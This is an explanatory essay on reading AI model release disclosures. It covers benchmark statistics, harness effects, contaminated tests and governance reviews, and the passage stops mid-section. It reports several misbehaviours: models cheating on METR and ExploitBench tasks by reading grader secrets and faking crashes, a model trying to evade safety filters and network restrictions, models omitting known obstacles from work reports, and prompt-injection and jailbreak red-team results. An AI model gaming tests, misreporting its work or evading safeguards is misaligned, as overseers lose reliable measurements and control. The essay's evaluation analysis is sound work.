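# What benchmarks, red-team findings and governance reviews can prove in AI model release disclosures

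## What does an AI model release disclosure contain?

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a release disclosure the same day. This document describes what the model can do, what harm it might cause and what the company has done to prevent that harm. The largest developers mainly publish these disclosures as system cards, which describe a model together with the safeguards around it. OpenAI calls its *GPT-5.6 System Card* a detailed report of the company's work to understand and mitigate the model's safety risks before deployment.

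A system card contains three kinds of evidence. Benchmark scores come from fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Red-team findings come from people, or other AI models, who try to make the model or its safeguards fail. An account of the governance review describes how people inside the company examined the evidence and approved the release. All three can look much alike, with a number followed by a reassuring conclusion, but they support different conclusions, so readers have to distinguish them before judging what a card proves.

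### From model cards to system cards

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the "model card" in a paper that circulated in 2018 and appeared at a conference in 2019. The card was meant to be a page or two, released with a trained model, so that users would know who built the model, what it was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. A card that short can cover a program like one of their examples, which detects smiles in photographs.

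A document about the model alone can't cover a chatbot with tools, filters and a hundred million users, because the same model can be fairly safe behind one set of filters and dangerous behind another. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare the model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without a chassis, wheels and steering. They credit Meta with formalising the system card, on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact.

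Developers never settled on one format for these disclosures. According to Sidhpurwala and colleagues, by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for their frontier models, Meta had 22 system cards for the systems behind Facebook and Instagram, Microsoft wrote "Transparency Notes", and Google kept the name "model card". Some models don't get their own card. For example, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists among its recent publications an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra.

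### Inside two current cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, is 193 pages long. It has a summary and a short introduction, followed by seven chapters on catastrophic risks, cybersecurity, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), the model's welfare, and capabilities.

Benchmark scores fill the capabilities chapter, which is more than forty pages long and ranges from software engineering to healthcare. They also appear in the safety chapters, where Anthropic uses virology and hacking tests to gauge danger. The red-team material is more scattered. Some is in the cybersecurity chapter, under the robustness of safeguards, and more is in the chapter on agents, where outside testers tried prompt injection (hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model will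 read). The alignment chapter adds an automated audit of the model's behaviour and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The governance review takes up a few pages at the start of the chapter on catastrophic risks, where Anthropic explains its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for severe risks. Staff test the model at several points in training, compare the results with the policy's thresholds and make a final determination about the version they plan to release. The contents list has no heading for who made the release decision or whether anyone objected.

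Part of the reasoning also appears in a separate Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes on its own schedule and which covers all its models at once. Each system card explains only what the new model changes, so an old card may give a risk estimate that has since been revised. In July the company put the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 at "very low". Anthropic (2026) explains on its Transparency Hub, a site of plain summaries, that it raised its estimate of alignment risk to "low" in August because incidents during cybersecurity testing had left it less certain.

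OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It is a set of web pages with a PDF attached, and it begins with a change log. OpenAI groups the capability tests by the decision they inform. It lists evaluations "used to assess High biological capabilities" under a separate heading from "additional informational assessments", so readers can see which tests counted toward the company's determination. Anthropic similarly uses a table to match each biological test to a type of threat.

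The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the highlights that OpenAI put at the front of the card, several of which are unflattering. The models had become less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), and OpenAI adjusted their refusals in response. Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Both models more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on their own work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted the following day, describes a safety review before each stage from training to release. It also says, more loosely, that determinations "may be reviewed" with the company's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders.

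### Capability thresholds

Both cards rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each area it tracks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that a "High" model could amplify existing routes to severe harm and a "Critical" model could open unprecedented ones. Under the policy itself, the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risks of a High model before deploying it. For a Critical model, it must also do so during development, whether or not it plans a release.

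OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) defines Critical cybersecurity capability as the ability of a model with the right tools to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 models meet that threshold, as thezvi reports, and that Astra alone reaches High for AI self-improvement.

Anthropic sets its capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons according to whom a model could help. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

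A developer can treat a model as past a threshold without having found that it is. Anthropic admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 meets CB-1, but applies the matching safeguards as a precaution. It explains that once those safeguards are in place, the exact answer matters less and the card may discuss it in less detail. The statement "we treat the model as CB-1" therefore reflects the company's caution and is only weak evidence that the model meets the threshold.

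### The conditions behind a result

A result belongs to a particular version of the model, in a particular set-up, with particular safeguards.

The version is a snapshot, a saved state of the model from during or after training. Anthropic says its Opus 5 results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on, unless the card specifies otherwise. For the biological tests, however, the company ran several snapshots and reported the highest score any of them reached on each test. This is a sensible way to estimate the model's maximum capability, but the score may come from a different snapshot than the one customers use.

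The set-up is the harness, meaning the software, tools, prompts and budgets through which a model takes a test. It can change which model scores higher. In one of Anthropic's tests, built with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model studies a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of other sequences and designs new ones. With two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), Opus 5 had higher median results than Claude Mythos 5, a stronger model overall by Anthropic's account. When Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts, 24 hours and two million tokens, Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure but one. The same card therefore contains results that could be used to support ranking either model higher at RNA design.

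Mistakes in running a benchmark can also make the published scores wrong. Nineteen days after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs (OpenAI, 2026).

Test results also depend on which safeguards are active. A filter outside the model can hide what the model would do without it, so developers and outside testers run versions both with and without the protection. A common unprotected version is the "helpful-only" model, which lacks the safeguards against harmful requests. Its scores indicate what someone who defeated those safeguards might get, while the production version's results indicate what an ordinary user would encounter.

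SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much a model's results can differ with and without safeguards. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested a single snapshot of Astra under several safeguard configurations. The tests included requests for help evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Every variant with full production safeguards refused, but an early variant with the outer filters switched off rarely did. The refusals therefore depended almost entirely on the filters, which production results alone would not have revealed. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

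### What produces each kind of evidence

The surest way to tell the three kinds of evidence apart is by how they were produced. A benchmark score comes from running a fixed test. A red-team finding comes from searching for a failure, with the freedom to change tactics along the way. Governance evidence comes from following a procedure and recording the decisions made.

The table gives one example of each kind of finding. The benchmark example comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the launch announcement for those models. In the red-team example, the security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it 200 times on each of 54 scenarios.

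| Kind | Sample finding | Strongest claim it permits | A claim that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | GPT-6.2 Astra scored 9 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (OpenAI) | On these tasks, in the harness OpenAI used, the new model does better than the old one by that margin | GPT-6.2 Astra is the best model in the world for scientists |
| Red-team finding | 58% of the attacker's attempts on coding tasks worked against Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | This attacker can hijack Haiku 4.5 in these scenarios, when the model runs without the product's extra protections | Prompt injection succeeds in 58% of coding sessions with Haiku 4.5 |
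| Governance review | Anthropic determined that Opus 5 does not cross CB-2 (Anthropic) | Anthropic applied its policy to the evidence it had in July 2026 and reached this verdict | Opus 5 cannot help a team of experts to develop a new weapon |

Disclosures do overreach in the way the benchmark row describes. OpenAI says it believes Astra is the best model in the world for scientists, but the two benchmarks it offers as support leave out much of what scientists do. One covers scientific work that a model can do in a computer terminal, and the other asks it to interpret biological data and run experiments on a simulated system.

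A result can be a number without being a benchmark score. The 58% in the table measures how often a search succeeded, and it would change with a better or worse attacker. But testers can turn attacks that once succeeded into a benchmark by putting them in a fixed list and running every new model against it. A static set like this is a benchmark, wherever the attacks came from, because nobody is looking for new ones. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate entries for "static" and "multiturn" jailbreak evaluations.

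Some evidence is not clearly a benchmark result, a red-team finding or a governance review. During internal use of Opus 5, monitoring caught the model trying to get round safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic reports that these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. They arose while the model was working, not during a test or a deliberate attack. Like a red-team finding, this evidence shows that a failure occurs, but it also has a natural denominator, the number of monitored outputs.

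### Evidence, claim and reasoning

A system card contains evidence (what happened in a test or review), claims (what the company concludes) and the reasoning that links the two. The reasoning is often the shortest part, though most disagreement should be about it.

Anthropic concludes, for example, that Opus 5 falls short of CB-2 and is less capable than Mythos 5 in this area, though the scores alone suggest otherwise. On the RNA task, Opus 5 beat the 75th percentile of the 57 human participants, who came from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. In another test, on whether altered virus shells would assemble, it used its own knowledge to outperform a specialised protein model. Across the automated tests, it performed about as well as Mythos 5, and sometimes slightly better.

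The conclusion that Opus 5 does not cross the threshold rests on a comparison with Mythos 5. The automated tests are narrow and well specified, whereas the threshold concerns whole projects from design to deployment. On a longer project, Opus 5 did worse than Mythos 5, which an earlier assessment had placed below the threshold.

In the longer, harmless project, each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a campaign that would produce 30 proteins that bind one muscle-regulating protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 tried twice, at different effort settings, and got stuck checking its own work both times. One attempt yielded 17 unranked designs after the model dropped the requirement to avoid binding the similar protein. The other yielded no designs, and the model produced no output for the last eight hours.

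So the key step in the argument rests on three runs, two of which used an early snapshot of Opus 5 rather than the released model. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not run these experiments at scale. Earlier reports and the RNA results with more time add a little support. But Anthropic held no expert red-teaming sessions on biology and ran no uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people at a task. It said these were unnecessary because Opus 5 does not push capabilities beyond Mythos 5, which is the conclusion those tests were most likely to overturn. That conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence for it is much weaker than a 193-page document would suggest.

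### What the law requires

Until recently, all of this disclosure was voluntary. Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for rules such as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a model, with basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A system card can serve as the report. The assessments and results call for benchmark or red-team evidence, though the developer chooses which, and the steps under the framework call for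 governance evidence. The act also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an overclaim about that risk in a system card can violate the act.

The European code covers method in more detail. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Before placing a model with systemic risk on the market, a signatory prepares a Safety and Security Model Report. The report must contain the results of model evaluations, with random samples of inputs and outputs so that others can interpret the scores. Evaluations must have high scientific and technical rigour, which covers internal validity (whether the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test), external validity (whether it carries over to conditions outside the test) and reproducibility. For governance evidence, signatories must justify why the remaining risk is acceptable,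 name conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how they decided to proceed. The code thus explicitly requires reasoning that a typical system card gives only briefly. The full report goes to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law in requiring developers to publish a safety framework and a report at release, so it calls for the same mix of evidence. It is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Neither state's law nor the European code sets a score at which a company must withhold a model.

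## What claim does a benchmark score support?

A benchmark score supports a bounded claim, one that states the conditions under which it holds. The full claim is that a specific model snapshot scores p, with error e, on specific tasks under a given harness, budget and scoring rule. If a writer omits any of these terms, the claim covers more than the test did. Most bad benchmark claims arise this way, even though the number in them is usually correct.

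### One result written out in full

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 produced 99 full arbitrary code execution (ACE) exploits on a cybersecurity benchmark. An ACE exploit lets the attacker run any code they like inside the target program. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes the test, which uses 41 known bugs in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed the bug, and must write a working attack.

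The 99 needs a denominator, and Anthropic doesn't print one. The company ran five trials per bug in two versions of the test, or "arms". In the plain arm, the model made a single uninterrupted attempt. In the other arm, if the model stopped early, the harness told it to keep trying. That makes 41 × 5 × 2 = 410 runs. Each run can count only once, because Lee and Brumley's harness treats the arms as separate runs and ends a run at its first full success. The success rate is therefore 99 out of 410, or 24%. (This takes "five trials" to mean five in each arm, as in Lee and Brumley's data on earlier Claude models. If it meant five in total, the rate would be 48%.)

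The bounded claim then looks like this:

The final snapshot of Claude Opus 5 achieved full code execution in 24% of runs, give or take about 10 percentage points, on 41 patched V8 bugs. Its production safeguards were off, and it could read the fixes for the bugs. The runs used Lee and Brumley's harness with longer time limits and 300 turns per run. An exploit counted only if it worked three times out of three.

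That's a mouthful, but every part of it rules something out.

The safeguards were off, so the result isn't what an ordinary customer would see. A few pages later, the same card gives hacking results from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute tested early checkpoints of Opus 5, so the two sets of results don't describe quite the same model.

Anthropic used the benchmark's own harness but raised the time limit for a run from five hours to twelve and capped each tool call at 30 minutes, so that the number of turns would remain the real limit. A turn is one round of thinking plus one tool call. Lee and Brumley chose to limit turns because a spending cap would disadvantage models with high prices and a time cap would disadvantage models on slow servers. They point to ExploitGym, another benchmark of this kind, where some models got about eight times as many turns as others in the same two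 hours. But equal turns don't mean equal computation, because the models they tested differed about threefold in how much text they produced per turn.

The tasks limit the claim most, because every bug is already public, the model can read its fix, and all 41 bugs are in one piece of software. The benchmark doesn't measure how well Opus 5 finds new bugs. Anthropic tests that separately, using open-source projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz programme, with different results. Opus 5 made some progress on 79.4% of targets, almost the same as Mythos 5's 80%, but it built only 4 complete exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5.

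The same model behavior can produce different scores under different scoring rules. Lee and Brumley divide an attack into 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to full control, and award a flag for each. Their grader runs every submission in three rounds with different memory layouts and counts a step only if it works in all three, so an unreliable exploit earns nothing. From the same set of runs, Anthropic could truthfully report that Opus 5 captured 10.14 flags per run in the arm with reminders, captured 70% of the available flags when three runs per bug are pooled, or fully succeeded 24% of the time. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. Readers need to know whether that figure counts flags, bugs or runs, and over how many attempts, before comparing it with Anthropic's.

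### How precise is the number?

A benchmark score is uncertain because the model may answer differently next time and because the people who built the benchmark could have picked different tasks. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a benchmark suite, addresses the first problem by repeating every test 30 times. Most commercial models offer no reliable way to reproduce a run exactly, so a single score is one sample from a random process.

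Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the statistics for both. The starting point is to treat the tasks as a random sample from a much larger imaginary pool of similar tasks. If each task is simply passed or failed, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of successes and n is the number of independent results. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. For ExploitBench, p is 0.24 and n is 410, so the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval is about ±4 points.

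The ±4-point interval is too narrow, because runs on the same bug are not independent. Bugs range from easy to nearly impossible, so a model that fails on a bug once will probably fail on it again. If all ten runs on each bug always agreed, nine of them would add no information, so n would be 41 and the interval would be ±13 points. The correct margin is somewhere between ±4 and ±13 points.

Miller recommends a "clustered" standard error, which uses the data to estimate how much grouped questions affect the uncertainty. It starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for every pair of results in the same group. If results in a group tend to fall on the same side of the average, these terms increase the variance and widen the interval. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the standard error was 1.34 points with clustering and 0.44 without it. On another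 reading test, RACE-H, clustering increased the standard error by only about 10%.

An outsider can't do this calculation for Opus 5 without the results for each bug, so the next best option is to use an agreement figure from another study. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, with two different prompts. They measured how often runs on the same problem agree, on a scale from 0 (no more often than runs on different problems) to 1 (always). The values ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74. With R runs per task and agreement ρ, the correct interval is √(1 + (R − 1)ρ) times as wide as the naive one. ExploitBench has ten runs per bug across the two arms, which gives the following intervals.

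| Agreement between runs on the same bug | 95% interval around 24% |
|---|---|
| 0 (all 410 runs independent) | ±4 points |
| 0.59 (lowest in Zhou and colleagues) | ±10 points |
| 0.74 (median in Zhou and colleagues) | ±11 to 12 points |
| 1 (runs always agree) | ±13 points |

Exploits are probably less repeatable than short programs. Lee and Brumley found that Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, typically succeeded in two runs out of three on the bugs it could fully exploit. Agreement of about 0.5 would give the ±10 points used in the bounded claim above. This is a rough estimate, and Anthropic could produce a proper one in an afternoon.

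More runs on the same bugs wouldn't help much. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models passed or failed about 80% of problems on all five runs, which leaves little randomness to average away. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. In Miller's worked example, repetition removes up to two-thirds of the variance, but the example assumes that problems are spread evenly from easy to hard, whereas Zhou and colleagues found them clustered at the two ends. Their result comes from one benchmark and a fairly low randomness setting, so the exact percentages won't apply to hacking tasks. Still, testing a model on more V8 bugs should reveal more about its ability on such bugs than repeating the same ones.

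The right interval also depends on what the reader wants to conclude. If the claim is only about these 41 bugs, the choice of bugs adds no uncertainty and only the randomness between runs matters, so ±4 is, if anything, too wide. If the claim is about V8 bugs in general, ±4 is far too narrow. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern on their benchmark, where the naive interval was about twice as wide as it should be for claims about the benchmark's own items and half as wide as it should be for claims about such items in general.

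Results from small tests need particularly careful interpretation. Anthropic reproduces results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Opus 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts. A standard 95% confidence interval for that success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. Ten attempts on one simulated network provide almost no statistical evidence about success rates on other networks.

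### Comparing two models

A single score rarely means much by itself, and most readers want to know which model is better. Miller uses two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how comparing scores can mislead. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics test. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, a coding test, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, a test of school mathematics in several languages. Once sampling error is included, only Galleon's lead on MATH is too large for chance to easily explain, even though it is the smallest of the three. MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has 164 and MGSM has 250 problems in translation.

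The best comparison is a paired one, which takes the difference between the two models on each task and then averages the differences. Hard tasks tend to be hard for both models, so much of the noise cancels out. If r is the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

and a high r makes it much smaller.

Mythos 5 achieved 132 full successes on ExploitBench, or 32% of runs, 8 points more than Opus 5. That lead is real on these 41 bugs, since randomness between runs contributes at most about ±6 points to the difference. It is less certain for V8 bugs in general. If a model's runs on the same bug always had the same outcome, the error in the difference would be ±19 points, treating the two models' results as independent. Their results would need a correlation above roughly 0.83 for an 8-point lead to exceed the error.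 A table of results per bug would settle whether the lead extends to V8 bugs in general.

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5 is well behind Mythos 5 at writing exploits also has support from tests other than ExploitBench. Several tests with different tasks that agree on the order are much better evidence than one test with many runs. In a test with 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 trials and Opus 5 in 131, a gap of 36 percentage points. Even if only the 50 categories count as independent, the error on the difference is about ±16 points. It could be somewhat larger, because models choose which crash to develop and trials from different categories may converge on the same bug. Mythos 5 also leads by 47.0% to 33.7% on CyScenarioBench, a test of longer hacking operations. That test has only nine challenges, so its result is weak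 evidence by itself, but it points the same way.

Benchmark scores usually don't support the claim that one model is better than its close neighbour on a leaderboard. When Zhou and colleagues ranked 16 models with correct intervals, they could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller, cheaper GPT-4.1-mini.

The same problem affects indices that merge many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic maintains its own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, scaled so that the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores 130. Opus 5 scores 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scores 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). A gap of 0.8 points is no reason to prefer either model when the intervals are eight or nine points wide. Anthropic itself calls Opus 5 nominally the highest it has measured and statistically indistinguishable from Mythos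 5. The overlap doesn't prove that the models are equal, since a paired comparison can reveal a difference that separate intervals hide.

The intervals may be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and based the intervals on the spread of the results. For a simple average, this method gives a spread half the standard error, because every subset contains most of the benchmarks. Anthropic doesn't mention correcting for this. The scores are also based on different numbers of benchmarks, 40 for Opus 5 and 67 for Mythos 5.

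### Does the test measure the ability in its name?

A score can be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the quality people say it measures. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers can't observe intelligence or extraversion directly and have to argue that a questionnaire measures them.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks argue for this. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. A team of 29 experts then selected the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each paper, a reviewer answered 21 questions about the phenomenon (the ability the benchmark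 was meant to measure), the task, the metric and the claims.

The GSM8K benchmark is meant to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning (the phenomenon). Models answer word problems from primary-school mathematics (the task), and each final answer is checked for an exact match with the correct one (the metric). A model's score shows how often its final answers to these problems match, and any claim about its reasoning needs a further argument.

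Only 53.4% of the papers Bean and colleagues reviewed offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were testing, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, such as definitions of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. In 12.3% of cases, all the questions came from an easily available dataset, which can change what a test measures in ways that are easy to miss. For example, AIME, a mathematics exam popular as an AI benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A high score there wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, a known weakness of models. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so the advice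 in the sections above is still far from normal practice.

These percentages depend on judgement. In a sample of 46 papers, each read by two reviewers, agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also covers only academic papers up to 2024, and many of the benchmarks in current system cards are newer or belong to companies. Still, a benchmark's name and its appearance at a good conference are not enough to establish what it measures.

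ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley) does rather well by these standards. It tests models on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, with its normal defences switched on, and Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of the bugs in the benchmark. A high score is good evidence that a model can turn known V8 bugs into attacks. It's much weaker evidence of "cyber capability", which also includes finding bugs, moving through a network and avoiding detection.

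It would help to have a number for validity, as there is for precision. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis by a co-author of the review, tries to provide the basis for one. Social scientists use latent factor models, which look for a few hidden abilities that explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. Larger language models do better at almost everything, so the main "ability" this method finds in them is mostly a stand-in for size. Computer scientists have scaling laws, which predict performance from size but don't account for measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches, so that size affects a model's abilities, which in turn affect its scores, with some error.

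Kearns fitted all three approaches to results from a public leaderboard of open models. The combined approach fitted better than the latent factor model by measures that penalise needless complexity, and it predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the scaling-law approach did. This is encouraging, but it doesn't give readers a validity score to look up, and the method needs each model's size, which the largest developers generally keep secret. When a new model improves on five reasoning tests at once, some or all of the improvement may come from the model being bigger, so the five results may not be separate confirmations that it reasons better.

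### When the harness makes the difference

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that a model has to work out by acting in them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on its earlier work. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the Standard run.

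TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. This was 34 points higher than it scored in the Standard harness at maximum reasoning effort.

Both numbers are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives all of them the same simple aids. The Provider Adapter is probably closer to what a software developer would get from OpenAI's own tools, which is also worth knowing. OpenAI gave the 99.9% in its launch announcement, and people mistakenly compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake.

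A good part of the apparent jump from 7.8% to 99.9% comes from the harness, because the older model would also have gained from the change. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's scores tripled when it could retain its reasoning and condense its conversations. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

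Astra still ranks above Sol in the Standard harness, where its 62.7% is about eight times Sol's 7.8%, and no reasonable error bar would close that gap. The results also show that Astra can complete nearly everything in the test in at least one set-up. The size of the improvement is meaningful only within a single harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both harnesses, so readers have to check which one produced each score.

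Even a ranking can change with the set-up, as it did on the RNA task in the Opus 5 card. On ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley counted the bugs on which each model could at least build attack tools that work inside V8's protective sandbox. Without coaching messages from the harness, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed this on 16 bugs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 13. With them, GPT-5.5 rose to 22 and Gemini fell to 8, though some of Gemini's decline came from technical failures that ended runs early. A claim that one model is better than another is much safer if it holds in more than one harness.

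### Broken tasks and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software, and developers have used it for years to advertise coding ability. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. Anthropic still included it in the Opus 5 card five months later, alongside several newer coding tests.

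Faulty tests lower the score of a model that solves the problems itself, while exposure to the answers raises the score of a model that remembers them. If the tests for 16% of problems may reject correct solutions, a model that scores well above 84% was either lucky in how it wrote its solutions or remembers something about what the tests accept.

In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest level, Tier 4, went from 50 problems to 43. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, which on the corrected version means it solved every problem but one. Scores from before the correction come from a different test with the same name. Each of the 43 problems is worth more than two percentage points, and the usual formula for the standard error isn't useful for scores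 this close to 100%. It gives a perfect score a standard error of exactly zero, which is not credible.

Faulty tasks distort absolute scores more than rankings. If a test rejects correct answers, it usually does so for every model, so the better model tends to stay ahead. Exposure to test answers during training can distort rankings too, because it depends on what each company put in its training data. One model may have seen half the answers and another none, which would make their ranking unreliable.

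Outsiders can rarely check for exposure directly, but there are partial remedies. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent problems they could find, which they acknowledge reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. For two tests that involve searching the web, Anthropic lists the sites it blocked so that the model couldn't look up the answers. Another approach is to change details that shouldn't matter to someone who understands the question. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically shifted models' scores.

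### When the model cheats

Models sometimes pass a test without doing the task, and scorers then have to decide how to count those passes. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, faced this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

METR was trying to measure Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the measurement uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

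METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the figure rose above 270 hours, R&D World reports. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, but with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement of what Sol can do.

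All three figures come from the same runs of the same model. A reader who saw only "71 hours" or only "11.3 hours" could not tell how much the result depended on one scoring decision. METR deserves credit for publishing the range instead of a single, tidier number.

The 11.3-hour figure is still a reasonable estimate of something narrower than ability, namely how long a task Sol can complete half the time while following the rules. That may be more relevant to a customer who wants the work done properly. As an estimate of Sol's ability, the figure is probably too low, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, although any cheating METR failed to detect would tend to make it too high. The same problem weakens comparisons between models. Sol scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 under the normal rule, but that rule lowers the score of a model that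 cheats often more than that of one that rarely cheats.

It is better to design a test so that cheating doesn't raise the score. Lee and Brumley found two cheats in early versions of ExploitBench, reading the grader's secrets from disk and faking a crash, and disabled the functions that made them possible. This approach works when success leaves evidence that a program can check. In ExploitGym, a model has to capture a secret by exploiting one specified bug, but some models capture it through a different bug. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks with the intended bug, or 226 if any route counts. The lower figure is right for a claim about exploiting a given bug, and the higher one for a claim about breaking in. One weakness of the ExploitGym results, which Anthropic notes in its Opus 5 card, is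 that the model that wrote an exploit also judges whether it used the intended bug.

### Reporting only the best run

A model scores higher if it gets several attempts at each task and only the best one counts. If each run succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A 24% success rate per run becomes 56% for the best of three and 94% for the best of ten. In practice, the gain is smaller because runs on the same task tend to have the same result, but it can still be large.

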